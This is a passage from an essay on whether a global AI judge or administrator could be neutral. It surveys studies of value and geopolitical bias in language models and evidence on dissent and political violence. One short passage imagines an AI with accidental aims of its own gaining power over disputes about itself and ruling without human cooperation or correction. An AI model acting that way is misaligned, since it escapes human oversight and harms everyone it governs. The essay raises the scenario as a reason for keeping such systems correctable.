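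Calling a judge neutral can mean that it is even-handed, so that changing the names of the parties never changes the ruling, or that it favours no particular view of what matters in life. A judge that always put harvests above an old way of life could be neutral in the first sense but not the second, because it would rule against any upland region whose way of life conflicted with harvests.

### The people behind the judge

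Before an AI could judge anything, somebody would have to choose its aims, data and limits. In the reservoir dispute, the aim might be to produce the most food and health overall, to protect the people who are worst off, or to leave everyone with what they have unless they agree to a change. The last aim would decide the dispute in the upland assembly's favour, regardless of the effect on harvests.

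The data would also matter, because crop sales on the plains leave records of yields and prices, but few statistics record what it is worth to a family to farm where its ancestors did. Somebody would also have to decide whether the judge may rule on reservoirs at all, and what it may never do to make a region comply.

An AI judge has no career, which protects the parties from the judge's own interests but not from the interests of the people whose choices shaped it. Similarly, a statute is not necessarily neutral just because it has no nation or class.

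A careful defender of an AI judge would have many governments make the choices together and in public. This would be much better than leaving the choices to one company or state, and it would weaken Mouffe's claim that the judge must serve a single power. The governments would still have to prefer some aims to others, and stronger governments would probably get more of what they wanted.

Inspection would help people see what the governments had chosen, provided that the system followed its published principles. This is hard to check with present AI. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns its behaviour from huge amounts of text and from later training. Its developers can publish the principles they aimed for, but researchers have to question the model to find out what values it expresses.

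### What values do language models express?

Today's language models are the closest thing to a general-purpose artificial judge, though nobody built them to judge between states. Researchers have tested their values and their even-handedness.

The usual measure of values is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, work and government. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data of this kind. Their method places each country on a two-dimensional map using ten questions on matters such as trust, national pride and authority, according to *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses it. All five models came out close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele,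 2026) summarises the results. When Tao and colleagues gave the later models a national identity in the prompt, the answers moved closer to those of real people for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but a Western default remained.

American companies are not the only ones whose models lean towards American values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral views to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the difference only slightly.

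This gives Mouffe some unexpected support. She expects a universal judge to carry Western values because a Western power would impose them, but here they appear in models that Chinese companies built for themselves, probably because so much of the training text is in English. Values that spread this way fit fairly well with her description of a hegemony that has come to look natural, although no government planned it.

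Instructing a model to answer for a particular country brings its answers only a little closer to those of people there. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the distance between the models' answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the distance was about 0.34 when no country was mentioned, and it hardly changed when the model was told that the user came from the country in question. It fell to 0.31 when the model was told to answer as if it came from there, and to 0.27, a reduction of about a fifth, when it was told to predict how someone from there would answer. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction to predict reduced the distance only from 0.312 to 0.293.

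Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the spread of answers across a population. But the results still raise doubts about an AI judge, because the models were better at predicting what other people think than at answering from their point of view. A judge could likewise know exactly what the uplanders value and give it no weight. The models also improved least on questions about trust in institutions and democracy, which matter a great deal in disputes between governments.

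Local training has not solved the problem so far. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These models were small, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a large local model could do.

Czolgowski and Iyasele further trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the survey answers of the five American groups it had matched worst. They then tested it on a question about religion left out of the training. The mismatch for those five groups fell by 16.8 per cent, but groups of elderly Chinese people became the ones it matched worst. They tested only one question, so the result may not hold for others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, had a similar problem with a different technique. They adjusted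 three models internally to move them along one cultural dimension, and the models also shifted along another.

Engineers can therefore change a model's values, though not yet cleanly. Better techniques would let them choose the model's position more exactly, but it would still have one. Even the average of all the world's answers would be a position that many people reject.

### Do the names of the parties matter?

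An even-handed AI is a more realistic goal, because it only has to treat like cases alike. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view each person. Ratings differed between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, and the same model's ratings differed between languages. American models working in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese tended to favour Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

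Models from the same country differed too. Google's was more favourable to people with progressive views, and xAI's to defenders of national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues cite Mouffe. They think that regulators should not try to force neutrality on language models, and that a variety of models would be healthy by her standards. A global AI administrator would remove this variety from binding decisions, even if people could still consult other models.

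In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds to users, changes which countries a model favours. They described invented incidents between two countries to seven small models, before and after post-training, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training, but afterwards favoured it at average odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country, but that could still be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side.

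*PowerBench* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the developer's country matters so much. It tests 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries on opposite sides of the US-China rivalry, and finds that American and Chinese models lean toward the same side. *PowerBench* covers more models, and its result fits better with what Haslett and colleagues found about values. If this result is right, states could not make the judge even-handed just by preventing any single state from building it.

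Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, came closest to the test that two distrustful governments might run. They wrote 61 kinds of invented case about aggression, war crimes and other breaches of international law. Seven models then analysed 5,600 pairs of cases that were identical except that the attacker and the victim had swapped places. Another AI model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment, and the researchers checked its scores against those of a second AI model and two human annotators.

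Long answers always differ a little, so Abboud and colleagues also tested fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany as a baseline. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the baseline pairs, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. The scores were worst for China and Taiwan and for Russia and Ukraine, the sort of disputes for which people would want a world judge. One of the Qwen models rejected the premise of the case for one country but not the other in 22 per cent of the pairs that involved conflict or tension.

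Asking an AI judge for its reasons can make it less neutral. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models score the same two technical policies out of 100 and changed only which power supported them. GPT-5 gave the policies an average of 80.5 when the United States supported them, 66.6 when China did and 63.2 when Russia did. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored them almost the same whichever power supported them when it gave only a number. When Chupilkin also asked it for a short justification, its average score fell from 84.8 to 61.5 for policies with Chinese support and from 81.0 to 47.8 for those with Russian support.

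Each combination of policy and supporter had only ten runs, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Asking who supports a plan can also be sensible, since other states may not trust it. But if asking the system for reasons changes its verdict, inspectors cannot use those reasons to learn how it would have decided without the request. They would need to test a judge both with and without the request.

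A world judge would also hear cases in many languages. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty when asked in Chinese and in English. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that answers about Russia and Ukraine lean more towards Russia in the official languages of countries that give Ukraine less support in UN votes. States could have every case translated into one language first, but they would have to agree on which language to use.

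All this counts against using present models as judges, but it counts less against the hope that a future model could be even-handed. The smallest gap Abboud and colleagues found was half a point out of 15, and in the two model families where they could compare sizes, the larger model was more even-handed. They did not give the same cases to human lawyers, who might have done worse. Engineers can measure this kind of bias and try to reduce it, whereas a choice between harvests and an old way of life has no correct answer to measure against.

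### Adding up everyone's wishes

If no set of values is neutral, the designers might leave out their own and have the judge follow everyone's preferences. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious plan of this sort. But the many ways to combine preferences can give different results.

Suppose that 100 people vote on the reservoirs. Option A is to release a third more water, option B is to release no more, and option C is to release a little more. The voters rank the options as follows:

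| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so A wins with 40 votes. A runoff between the two leading options eliminates C. Its 25 supporters then switch to B, which beats A by 60 to 40. Under pairwise majority, an option must beat each of the others head to head, and C does so, by 60 to 40 against A and 65 to 35 against B. The same sincere preferences, correctly counted, produce a different winner under each rule, so whoever chooses the rule decides how much water the valleys lose.

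Many people will think C is the right answer, with good reason, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. But head-to-head votes do not always produce a winner. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The system then needs another rule to choose a winner.

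The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking must violate at least one of a short list of modest-looking conditions. Some methods are still better than others, but people have to decide which condition they care about least, and they may disagree about that too.

The designers also have to make choices before any voting starts. If the system leaves C off the list of options, B wins. If it takes the strength of people's wishes into account, as Yudkowsky proposed, a minority that would lose its home may outweigh a majority that would gain a little. The system would then need a way to compare how strongly different people feel. The result may also depend on whether only the river basin votes or the whole world does.

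States could try to agree on all this before they knew which disputes would arise, which would prevent the crudest manipulation. But they already know whether they would do better with one vote per person, which favors populous states, or one vote per state, which favors small ones.

### A judge with aims of its own

So far, this section has assumed that the judge has only the aims people gave it. A very capable AI might instead act on aims of its own, perhaps because its training produced them by accident. It could be quite even-handed between the uplands and the plains, since it might care about neither. But it would be both a party to and the judge of every dispute about its own power.

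A single global AI administrator would be a hegemon without a people behind it. No nation would be ruling the others, but the AI would also lack the people through whom opponents can influence a dominant state, such as taxpayers who tire of distant wars, allies who want something in return, and new leaders who may change course. An AI with its own aims would have to keep some people content for as long as it needed them to run its power stations. Once machines could do that work, it would not have to make concessions to anyone.

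"Hegemon" may even be too mild a word for such a ruler. Mouffe holds that people create every order through their own practices and can therefore challenge and replace it. An AI that no longer depended on anyone's cooperation could keep ruling even if everybody stopped believing in it. This is a strong reason not to appoint a judge that nobody can correct, but it does not apply to one whose aims people have set and can change.

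### Fair enough without being neutral

A defender of the AI judge can concede that it would not be neutral and still argue for having one. The rules of football favour some kinds of player over others, but teams still want a referee who applies them evenly. Two states with a water treaty might likewise ask the AI only how much water crossed the border last year and whether this broke the treaty. An AI with small, well-known errors could settle such a question much better than the stronger of the two states would. Bobbio's main concern was peace, and an imperfect judge may be enough to prevent a war.

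Mouffe cannot easily reject this reply, because according to her own theory no institution is neutral. She also claims that the judge "could only" be a global hegemon. If she means that a single power must back the judge, the claim is too strong, because many governments could set the judge's values together and keep the power to revise them.

But Mouffe is right that the judge could not be above politics. Its makers would have to prefer some values to others, and calling the result neutral would hide that choice from the people who lost by it. Somebody also has to judge what is "fair enough". The plains may be satisfied while the uplands are not, and the judge cannot be the one to decide which of them is right. Even a perfectly even-handed ruling would not answer the upland assembly's objection, which is to the principle behind the ruling, so the assembly would need somewhere else to appeal.

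How fair a judge must be depends on how much power it has. If a judge cannot enforce its rulings, states can ignore those they find biased, so even a moderately biased AI might be useful as an arbitrator. A judge that can enforce its rulings has to be acceptable to people who cannot refuse them. If its errors were small but always disadvantaged the same region, people there would have good reason to regard it as their enemy.

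## Does shutting out dissent lead to violence?

A region that always loses before the same judge may come to see the judge as an enemy, but many people who see their government as an enemy never take up arms against it. Mouffe claims that such people are more likely to turn to violence when they have no legitimate channel for their opposition. Social scientists have studied rebellion and terrorism closely enough to test this claim, at least for states.

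Mouffe offers some evidence of her own in *On the Political*. She writes that the end of the Cold War was followed by a "significant increase in terrorist attacks", and that this was no coincidence. In her account, the United States was imposing its economic model with little to stop it, Western powers more or less controlled the international organisations, and countries had far less chance of keeping a different kind of society.

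### Did terrorism rise after the Cold War?

Researchers usually define terrorism as violence, or the threat of it, by individuals or non-state groups against noncombatants to frighten a wider audience for a political purpose. An attack is domestic if the attackers, victims and location all belong to one country, and transnational if more than one country is involved, as on 11 September 2001. Mouffe is explaining violence against a world order, so transnational attacks matter most to her argument.

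Those attacks became less frequent. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) finds a marked decline from 1994 in ITERATE, a dataset that records only transnational attacks. The average fell from 358 attacks a year in 1968–2001 to 165 a year in 2002–2016, although the number began to climb again in 2012. Several years before Mouffe's book appeared, *Transnational Terrorism in the Post-Cold War Era* had described the decline as a dividend of the Cold War's end. Enders and Sandler presumed that fewer states were sponsoring terrorists and that industrial countries had become better at stopping them.

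Mouffe would have been right to say that terrorism had become deadlier. The average transnational attack killed or injured two people before 1990 and has killed or injured eight since. Gaibulloev and Sandler connect the increase with a change in the attackers. Left-wing groups had generally tried to limit casualties, whereas the religious fundamentalists who came to dominate in the 1990s wanted as many as possible. Schmitt's idea of the partisan might explain some of this, since a fighter whom the law treats as an outlaw has little reason to hold back. But the change began years before Bush declared his war on terror.

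Domestic attacks, which are far more common, rose from an average of 1,267 a year in 1970–2001 to 3,845 a year in 2002–16, according to the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which researchers compile from news reports. The timing of these increases does not fit Mouffe's argument. Gaibulloev and Sandler date them to 1975–92 and 2008–16, so the first ended soon after the Soviet Union collapsed and the second began after she had published.

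The regional figures are kinder to her. The table gives each region's share of transnational attacks, with the yearly number that the share implies.

| Region | 1968–2001 | 2002–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 37% (about 132 a year) | 13% (about 21) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 21% (75) | 3% (5) |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17% (61) | 35% (58) |
| East Asia and Pacific | 8% (29) | 5% (8) |
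| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% (25) | 23% (38) |
| North America | 6% (21) | 1% (2) |
| South Asia | 4% (14) | 20% (33) |

Europe and Latin America account for most of the fall in transnational attacks. The Middle East had about as many as before, and South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had more. The Middle East's share of domestic attacks also rose, from 9 to 37 per cent, as did South Asia's, from 13 to 35 per cent.

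American power probably contributed to this. Chenoweth (2012), in *Is Terrorism Still a Democratic Phenomenon?*, finds that terrorism increased in "anocracies", often weak regimes that are partly democratic and partly autocratic, and suggests the American-led occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan as a possible reason. Of the 52 religious fundamentalist groups formed between 2001 and 2006 that Gaibulloev and Sandler looked at, 23 emerged in Iraq after the invasion. But an invasion is a much more direct provocation than a world order without channels for dissent. Most of the world lived under the same American dominance without being occupied, and did not see this kind of increase.

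The share of terrorist attacks that hit American targets fell from 32 per cent in 1968–2001 to 27.4 per cent in 2002–16, and was only 15.3 per cent in the last four of those years. If people were attacking American dominance itself, one might expect the share to grow. Better protection may explain the fall, since terrorists often turn to easier targets. But in *Regime Types and Terrorism*, Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler (2017) found that an alliance with the United States had no robust influence on how much terrorism a country suffered.

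All these numbers need some care because the way the GTD's data were collected changed over time. START, the research consortium that maintains the GTD, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a private security company recorded attacks as they happened until 1997. The company lost its records for 1993. Researchers reconstructed the years from 1998 to 2007 afterwards, when some news sources had already disappeared, and improved their methods again in 2012. According to START's *History of the GTD*, comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the increase. Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev (2010), in *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism*, checked the GTD against ITERATE and concluded that the GTD undercounted attacks in much of the 1970s and overcounted them in much of the 1990s.

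The overcount makes the years just after the Cold War look more violent than they were, which would bias the data in Mouffe's favour, while the gaps from 1998 to 2007 would bias it against her. The decline in transnational attacks does not depend on the GTD, since ITERATE is a separate dataset. But neither dataset counts violence by governments, and both leave out most of the bombings in Iraq and Afghanistan, which a measure of armed resistance to American power should include.

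Mouffe's evidence does not show that shutting out dissent leads to violence. Transnational terrorism became rarer but deadlier under American dominance, and the places where violence grew had often suffered invasion or civil war.

### Why only a few people turn to terrorism

*Terror and Solidarity*, an essay on the *Telos* journal's blog, TELOSscope, accepts much of Mouffe's reading of Schmitt and even her preference for a multipolar world, but rejects her account of terrorism. It argues that people can still organise politically within nation states, even if those states are losing power, and questions why politics in Britain would leave terrorism as the only way to express a grievance. The author also finds it odd that Mouffe, who has spent her career insisting that politics has its own logic, treats terrorist groups as merely reacting to someone else's domination. Such groups also have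 their own aims and beliefs, including antisemitism and reactionary religious politics.

Mouffe could answer the point about Britain by arguing that although British voters can change their government, they cannot change the world order if every party that might win accepts it. People who object to that order would then have no political channel for this grievance, even if they have one for others. She could also repeat that she never claimed to have found the only cause of terrorism.

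Millions of people shared the grievances that Mouffe describes, but very few of them joined a terrorist group. Closed political channels cannot by themselves explain who those few were, because the channels were closed to everybody. Some groups would also refuse a channel if they had one, because they want to silence other people rather than argue with them. In the list of groups that Gaibulloev and Sandler use, 23 of the 36 left-wing groups that formed between 2001 and 2006 were based in free countries, where they could have stood for election. The religious groups fit Mouffe's view better, since 38 of the 52 were based in countries that were not free, though it was mostly their own rulers who had closed the channels.

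Mouffe's theory also gives little guidance on people who pretend to accept the rules. Thaler (2010), in *The Illusion of Purity*, imagines a "sleeper" who lives as an ordinary citizen until called to attack. If Mouffe treats the sleeper as an enemy, she comes close to the defenders of the war on terror, who argued that ordinary legal protections did not apply. If she gives him an adversary's protections, she needs norms that cover members and outsiders alike, but she distrusts universal norms. An administrator would face the same choice if it discovered a saboteur in the upland assembly.

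### Ethnic groups shut out of power

Civil wars provide a better test than terrorism, because whole groups of people differ in how much power they have. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used a dataset covering every politically relevant ethnic group in the world from 1946 to 2005, which records how much executive power each group's representatives held each year. An armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year began in a group's name in 146 of the 29,519 group-years.

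| The group's position | Group-years | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared independence | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

The table leaves out groups that dominated the state, since by definition they could not rebel against it. Powerless groups had no representatives in national or regional government, and governments deliberately kept the next category out of both. Groups that had declared their territory independent were already defying the state, and all of them fought at some point, so their very high rate is weak evidence of the effect of exclusion.

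Poor countries have more civil wars, and large groups find it easier to fight. After accounting for these and other differences, Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups were still about three times as likely to begin a conflict as groups with a share of central power. Groups whose power had fallen within the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to begin one.

This strongly supports a version of Mouffe's claim but does not prove cause and effect, since a government may exclude a group because it expects the group to rebel. Older studies also disagreed with one another, and one study of the 1980s linked political discrimination to less rebellion. Cederman and colleagues suspect this was because those studies used data on mobilised minorities and largely left out the groups in power, so they had little to compare the minorities with.

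Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug later reached a similar conclusion in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*. They built new measures of political and economic inequality between groups and found that grievances do help to explain who fights.

Even so, fewer than 1 in 100 excluded groups began a conflict in an average year. But the risk adds up. If the yearly rate stayed constant, an excluded group would have roughly a 28 per cent chance of beginning at least one conflict in 50 years, compared with about 15 per cent for a group that shared power. A ruler with 300 excluded groups could expect about two new conflicts every year.

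Regional autonomy has the lowest rate in the table, which suggests that people may not need a share of central power if they can run their own affairs. But after controlling for other differences, the researchers could not show that autonomous groups were more peaceful than senior partners in government, and their estimate had autonomous groups as slightly less peaceful. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that excluding large parts of the population makes rebellion more likely, but also that violent infighting becomes more likely when many competing elites share power in a divided state.

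An AI administrator would reduce every government's power as soon as it took office. If the effect of a recent loss of power carries over, its first years would be its most dangerous, especially among peoples used to ruling themselves. The upland region would resemble the groups with regional autonomy, because it would have an assembly but no share in the final decision. It would also have just lost the power to keep its own sluices shut.

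People might resent an AI less than a human government because it has no ethnic group of its own to favour. The ethnic conflict researchers think people rebel partly because they do not want to be ruled by another ethnic group, which will probably favour its own members with jobs, services and lenient judges. If the uplanders believed an AI would not do this, they might accept decisions from it that they would never accept from a government of plains people.

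### The harshest states are not the most violent

Terrorism isn't most common in the most repressive countries, although one might expect it to be if closed channels lead to violence. In *Autocracies and Terrorism*, Wilson and Piazza (2013) compared 161 countries from 1970 to 2006 and found that single-party regimes had consistently less domestic and international terrorism than military regimes or democracies. They argue that this is because a ruling party can threaten its opponents but can also win them over with favours and a place in the organisation, while other autocrats have fewer alternatives to force.

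Gaibulloev and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, with terrorism less common in strict autocracies and full democracies than in the regimes between them. Political openness gives people peaceful ways to pursue their aims, but it also makes attacks easier to organise and harder for the police to prevent. In a partly open regime, people may have enough freedom to plot but not enough influence to make plotting pointless. The curve also helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers whose sample contained mostly strong democracies would see terrorism fall as countries became more open, while those who studied many half-open regimes could see it rise.

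The evidence supports Mouffe on the democratic half of this curve, where people with more say commit less terrorism, but it contradicts her on the autocratic half.

Mouffe has a partial defence, because people with almost no peaceful options may start a war instead of planting bombs. Gaibulloev and Sandler report a model by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita in which rebels choose between conventional fighting and irregular tactics such as terrorism. Rebels use irregular tactics most when peaceful opportunities are moderate, because few people then want to join them but extremists are still willing to fight. With fewer peaceful opportunities, more people would join, and the rebels could fight in the open. A country could therefore have little terrorism because it was on the way to civil war.

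The data may also understate violence in dictatorships. A government that controls the press can keep an attack out of the papers and therefore out of the databases. The databases also omit state violence, so a regime that terrorises its own people can look peaceful. Counting casualties instead of attacks also changes the comparison. *Fighting Terrorism*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, defends democracies on the ground that they are significantly better at keeping casualties low.

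Some regimes allow very little opposition and remain fairly calm for decades, so less political voice does not always mean more violence.

### What calm would mean under an AI administrator

An administrator with very good surveillance could be the calmest regime. Suppose ten people in the uplands decide to blow up a pumping station. They have to find one another, agree on a plan, buy explosives and travel to the site. A system that reads messages, monitors payments and recognises faces has a chance to detect them at every step, and one detection is enough. A human secret police might collect the same information, but it would need a great many officers to read it.

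The administrator could also give its opponents something to lose, as successful single-party regimes do. It could offer each valley family a new farm and a generous pension, or find well-paid work for the assembly's best speakers. Some uplanders would accept because they were satisfied and others because they saw no point in refusing, but the two groups would look the same from outside.

This outcome is more likely if a rival explanation of civil war is right. Cederman and colleagues describe scholars who think grievances are far too common to explain something as rare as civil war. These scholars think civil war breaks out where a state is too weak to suppress a rebellion or where rebels can get rich by looting. They would expect a strong administrator to face few rebellions, however many people hated it.

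Half-measures could still backfire. Gaibulloev and Sandler conclude that many counterterrorism policies have unintended consequences, because attackers move to easier targets or the policy provokes a backlash. The administrator's surveillance would probably be harsh but patchy before it was complete, and during that time it might create new enemies faster than it caught the old ones.

If the administrator got through that stage, Mouffe's prediction would fail, but her complaint about the missing channels for dissent would still stand. Violence is one possible sign that people have been wronged, and effective enough policing can prevent the violence without correcting the wrong.

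A country can be calm even when many people oppose its government, as East Germany was. Its secret police had an enormous network of informers, and after the Soviet army put down an uprising in 1953, there was almost no open revolt for 36 years. In the autumn of 1989, hundreds of thousands of people filled the streets, and the government fell within weeks. Many of them had already opposed the government but kept quiet while it was dangerous to speak, and each protest showed others that they were not alone.

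A lack of violence under a global AI administrator would not prove that people accepted it. Nor would it support Mouffe's prediction that shutting out dissent leads to violence, because if both violence and its absence confirmed the prediction, no outcome could count against it. Mouffe would do better to drop the prediction in this case and object directly to the lack of a channel for dissent.

East Germany's revolution was also almost entirely peaceful. Shutting out dissent had not secured lasting consent, but it had not led to much bloodshed either. A theory in which exclusion leads directly to violence cannot explain this case.

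### Attacks on AI companies

People have already attacked AI systems, though not systems that govern them. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several driverless Waymo taxis. The protests were not about AI, and the cars may have been convenient targets because nobody was driving them.

Opposition to data centres has mostly taken ordinary political forms. In August 2025, residents of Tucson, Arizona, crowded into public meetings to object to a very large data centre, largely because of the water and electricity it would use. They had a realistic chance of winning, and the city council voted unanimously against the plan. The contrast with the burning cars in Los Angeles is not good evidence for Mouffe's view, because people in Los Angeles could vote as well, and two events chosen after the fact cannot establish a pattern.

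Hostility to companies is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI government. People angry at a firm can usually turn to the market or the government, but people angry at a world ruler would have no such outlet. That would make revolt against an administrator more likely than today's incidents suggest. But an administrator with a police force could frighten its opponents more than a company can, which would make revolt less likely. People also attack or oppose firms over jobs, noise, electricity bills and the wealth of their owners. An administrator that owned nothing and kept bills low might avoid these complaints and still leave the uplanders without a say.

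### A world with no outside

Every finding so far comes from a world of many states, where rebels usually look to other countries for sanctuary, weapons and government funding. Enders and Sandler thought that transnational terrorism declined partly because states withdrew their support. Under a global administrator, rebels would have no foreign sponsor or sanctuary, so a region with a serious grievance might find it much harder to fight than it would today.

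People under a single global administrator would also be unable to leave, as Bostrom noted of a bad singleton. Emigration takes many of the angriest people out of a country and gives the others a way to show what they think without fighting. East Germans began to leave in large numbers in the summer of 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria. Their departure embarrassed the government and encouraged those who stayed to protest. West German television had also shown East Germans every evening how their neighbours lived. Under a global administrator, people would have no other country to compare with their own.

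Under a single global administrator, discontent would build up because nobody could leave, but it would be less likely to turn into an armed movement. The data cannot show which effect would be stronger, because no government has ever ruled the whole world.

Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups are more likely to rebel when they make up a larger share of a country's population. A people that makes up a third of a country might be one-thousandth of the world, so a global administrator could outmatch any single people far more easily than most states can. Many peoples rebelling at once would be a much greater threat, though they would have to coordinate under the administrator's surveillance.

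Data from separate states would also have to be read differently for a world order. In the ethnic conflict data, an excluded group can see another group in the government. If an AI ruled everybody, every people would be equally excluded from the final decision. That might remove the envy that drives some rebellions, or it might give the whole world the same grievance. The distinction between domestic and transnational terrorism would disappear too, because every attack would happen within one political order. Domestic attacks would then be the better guide, and these became more frequent in the 2000s and 2010s, even if better counting explains part of the rise.

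The research supports a narrower forecast than Mouffe's. People who have recently lost power and are numerous enough to fight are much more likely to rebel when they have no share in government. A global administrator would create many such people at the start. Whether they fought would depend largely on how closely it could watch them and what it offered them to stay quiet.

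## Could a single AI order leave room for legitimate opposition?

A global administrator could give its opponents a lawful way to defeat it, instead of watching them or buying them off. Mouffe blames violence on a lack of legitimate channels for opposition, which suggests this remedy. But when Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two American scholars of international law, designed a new channel for the whole world, she rejected it.

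A better-designed global AI administrator might satisfy Mouffe if her objections apply only to plans like Falk and Strauss's, but no redesign could if they apply to every possible world institution.

### A parliament for the whole world

Falk and Strauss (2001) complained in *Bridging the Globalization Gap* that unelected bodies such as the World Trade Organization could put people out of work or raise the price of their medicines. Pressure groups and business leaders had found ways to influence these bodies, but neither could claim to speak for citizens as a whole. Falk and Strauss therefore proposed a parliament that the world's citizens would elect directly.

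About 20 countries could found an elected global assembly by treaty. Its powers would be mostly advisory at first, so governments would have little to fear. Campaigners would ask it for supportive resolutions, and their opponents would probably take part too, because otherwise they would concede the support of the only globally elected body. Falk and Strauss expected the assembly to gain formal powers as more groups brought their disputes to it. In an earlier article, *On the Creation of a Global Peoples Assembly* (2000), they argued that citizens' organisations could hold the elections without governments.

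Falk and Strauss's precedent is the European Parliament. As they point out in a reassessment of their plan (2024), it had largely advisory powers in 1958, held its first direct elections in 1979, and now makes law alongside the EU's other institutions.

Delegates would represent people instead of states, so they could form coalitions across borders. After the September 2001 attacks, Falk and Strauss also presented the parliament as an answer to terrorism, because frustrated people could try to influence its decisions. The two scholars thought extremists were unlikely to refuse to take part. According to a summary in *Entre différence et dialogue*, they pointed to the American Christian right, which took part in secular institutions it did not favour. They also expected support for violent groups to shrink once disadvantaged people saw their concerns being addressed by other means.

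This is very close to Mouffe's own theory. In *On the Political*, she agrees that terrorism needs a wider political explanation but calls their solution "thoroughly inadequate". She objects that they treat the state as the main problem and civil society as the answer. They hope that citizens' groups and the business leaders who meet at Davos will join forces against reluctant governments. She thinks they mistake democracy for a dialogue among particular interests that ends in consensus.

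Some of Falk and Strauss's writing supports Mouffe. In a newspaper article, they expected consensus-building among the delegates to encourage universal values over "more parochial concerns and beliefs". A small region could reasonably suspect that its way of life was among these parochial concerns.

But members of an elected assembly vote as well as talk, and some of them lose. Falk and Strauss expected its coalitions to form around competing world views and interests. Mouffe's complaint about Davos concerns the people who would found the parliament, and others could found one without them. Her broader objection does cover every world institution, but it depends on her claim that humanity cannot be a "we", which Abizadeh gives good reasons to doubt.

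The loss of self-government seems a stronger objection. Falk and Strauss wanted their parliament to challenge states' ability to opt out of collective efforts on matters such as the environment and weapons. A small people would gain a few votes in a large assembly and might lose the power to refuse to take part. Mouffe raises this objection against other cosmopolitans, and she could have raised it here.

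Falk and Strauss admit that their proposal never came close to succeeding. They blame growing inequality, the Bush presidency, the 2001 attacks and the Iraq war. They now see some hope in a multipolar world, because the United States and its allies might prefer a democratic global body to domination by another state. The multipolar world Mouffe recommends could therefore help create the global body she rejected.

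### Appeal, voice, replacement and exit

Suppose a global AI administrator finds that a stock of tuna is near collapse and halves the world's catch for ten years. It correctly predicts that the stock will recover and that the oceans will then yield more than they do now. People in a region where most families live off tuna accept the forecast but reject the quota. They say that ten years of such small catches would empty the harbours, because the young would leave and nobody would learn the trade. They want a smaller cut and a recovery that takes thirty years, even though the world would have less fish in the meantime.

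The region could have four kinds of protection:

| Protection | What the region could do |
|---|---|
| Appeal | Ask for a review of this quota and try to have it cancelled |
| Voice | Help to write the rules for later quotas |
| Replacement | Help to remove the administrator or change the aims it pursues |
| Exit | Leave the administrator's jurisdiction and set its own quota |

People can have a right of appeal, a voice in making the law, or a right of exit without having the others. The subjects of an absolute king might have had honest courts to appeal to but no say in the law. Britain had all three as a member of the European Union, and it used its right of exit in 2020.

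When voters remove a party, they usually remove its aims as well, but replacing an AI administrator might not change its aims. Engineers could install a newer model that pursued the same aims, and the quota would stay the same. They could also keep the old system and give it new aims. The fishers care about the aims, so a right to replace the system would do little for them by itself.

Letting regions leave is hard to combine with a worldwide order, and in the case of tuna fishing it would also be unfair. Tuna cross borders, so a region that left and kept fishing would take fish that everyone else was sparing.

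### Why Mouffe wants an opposition

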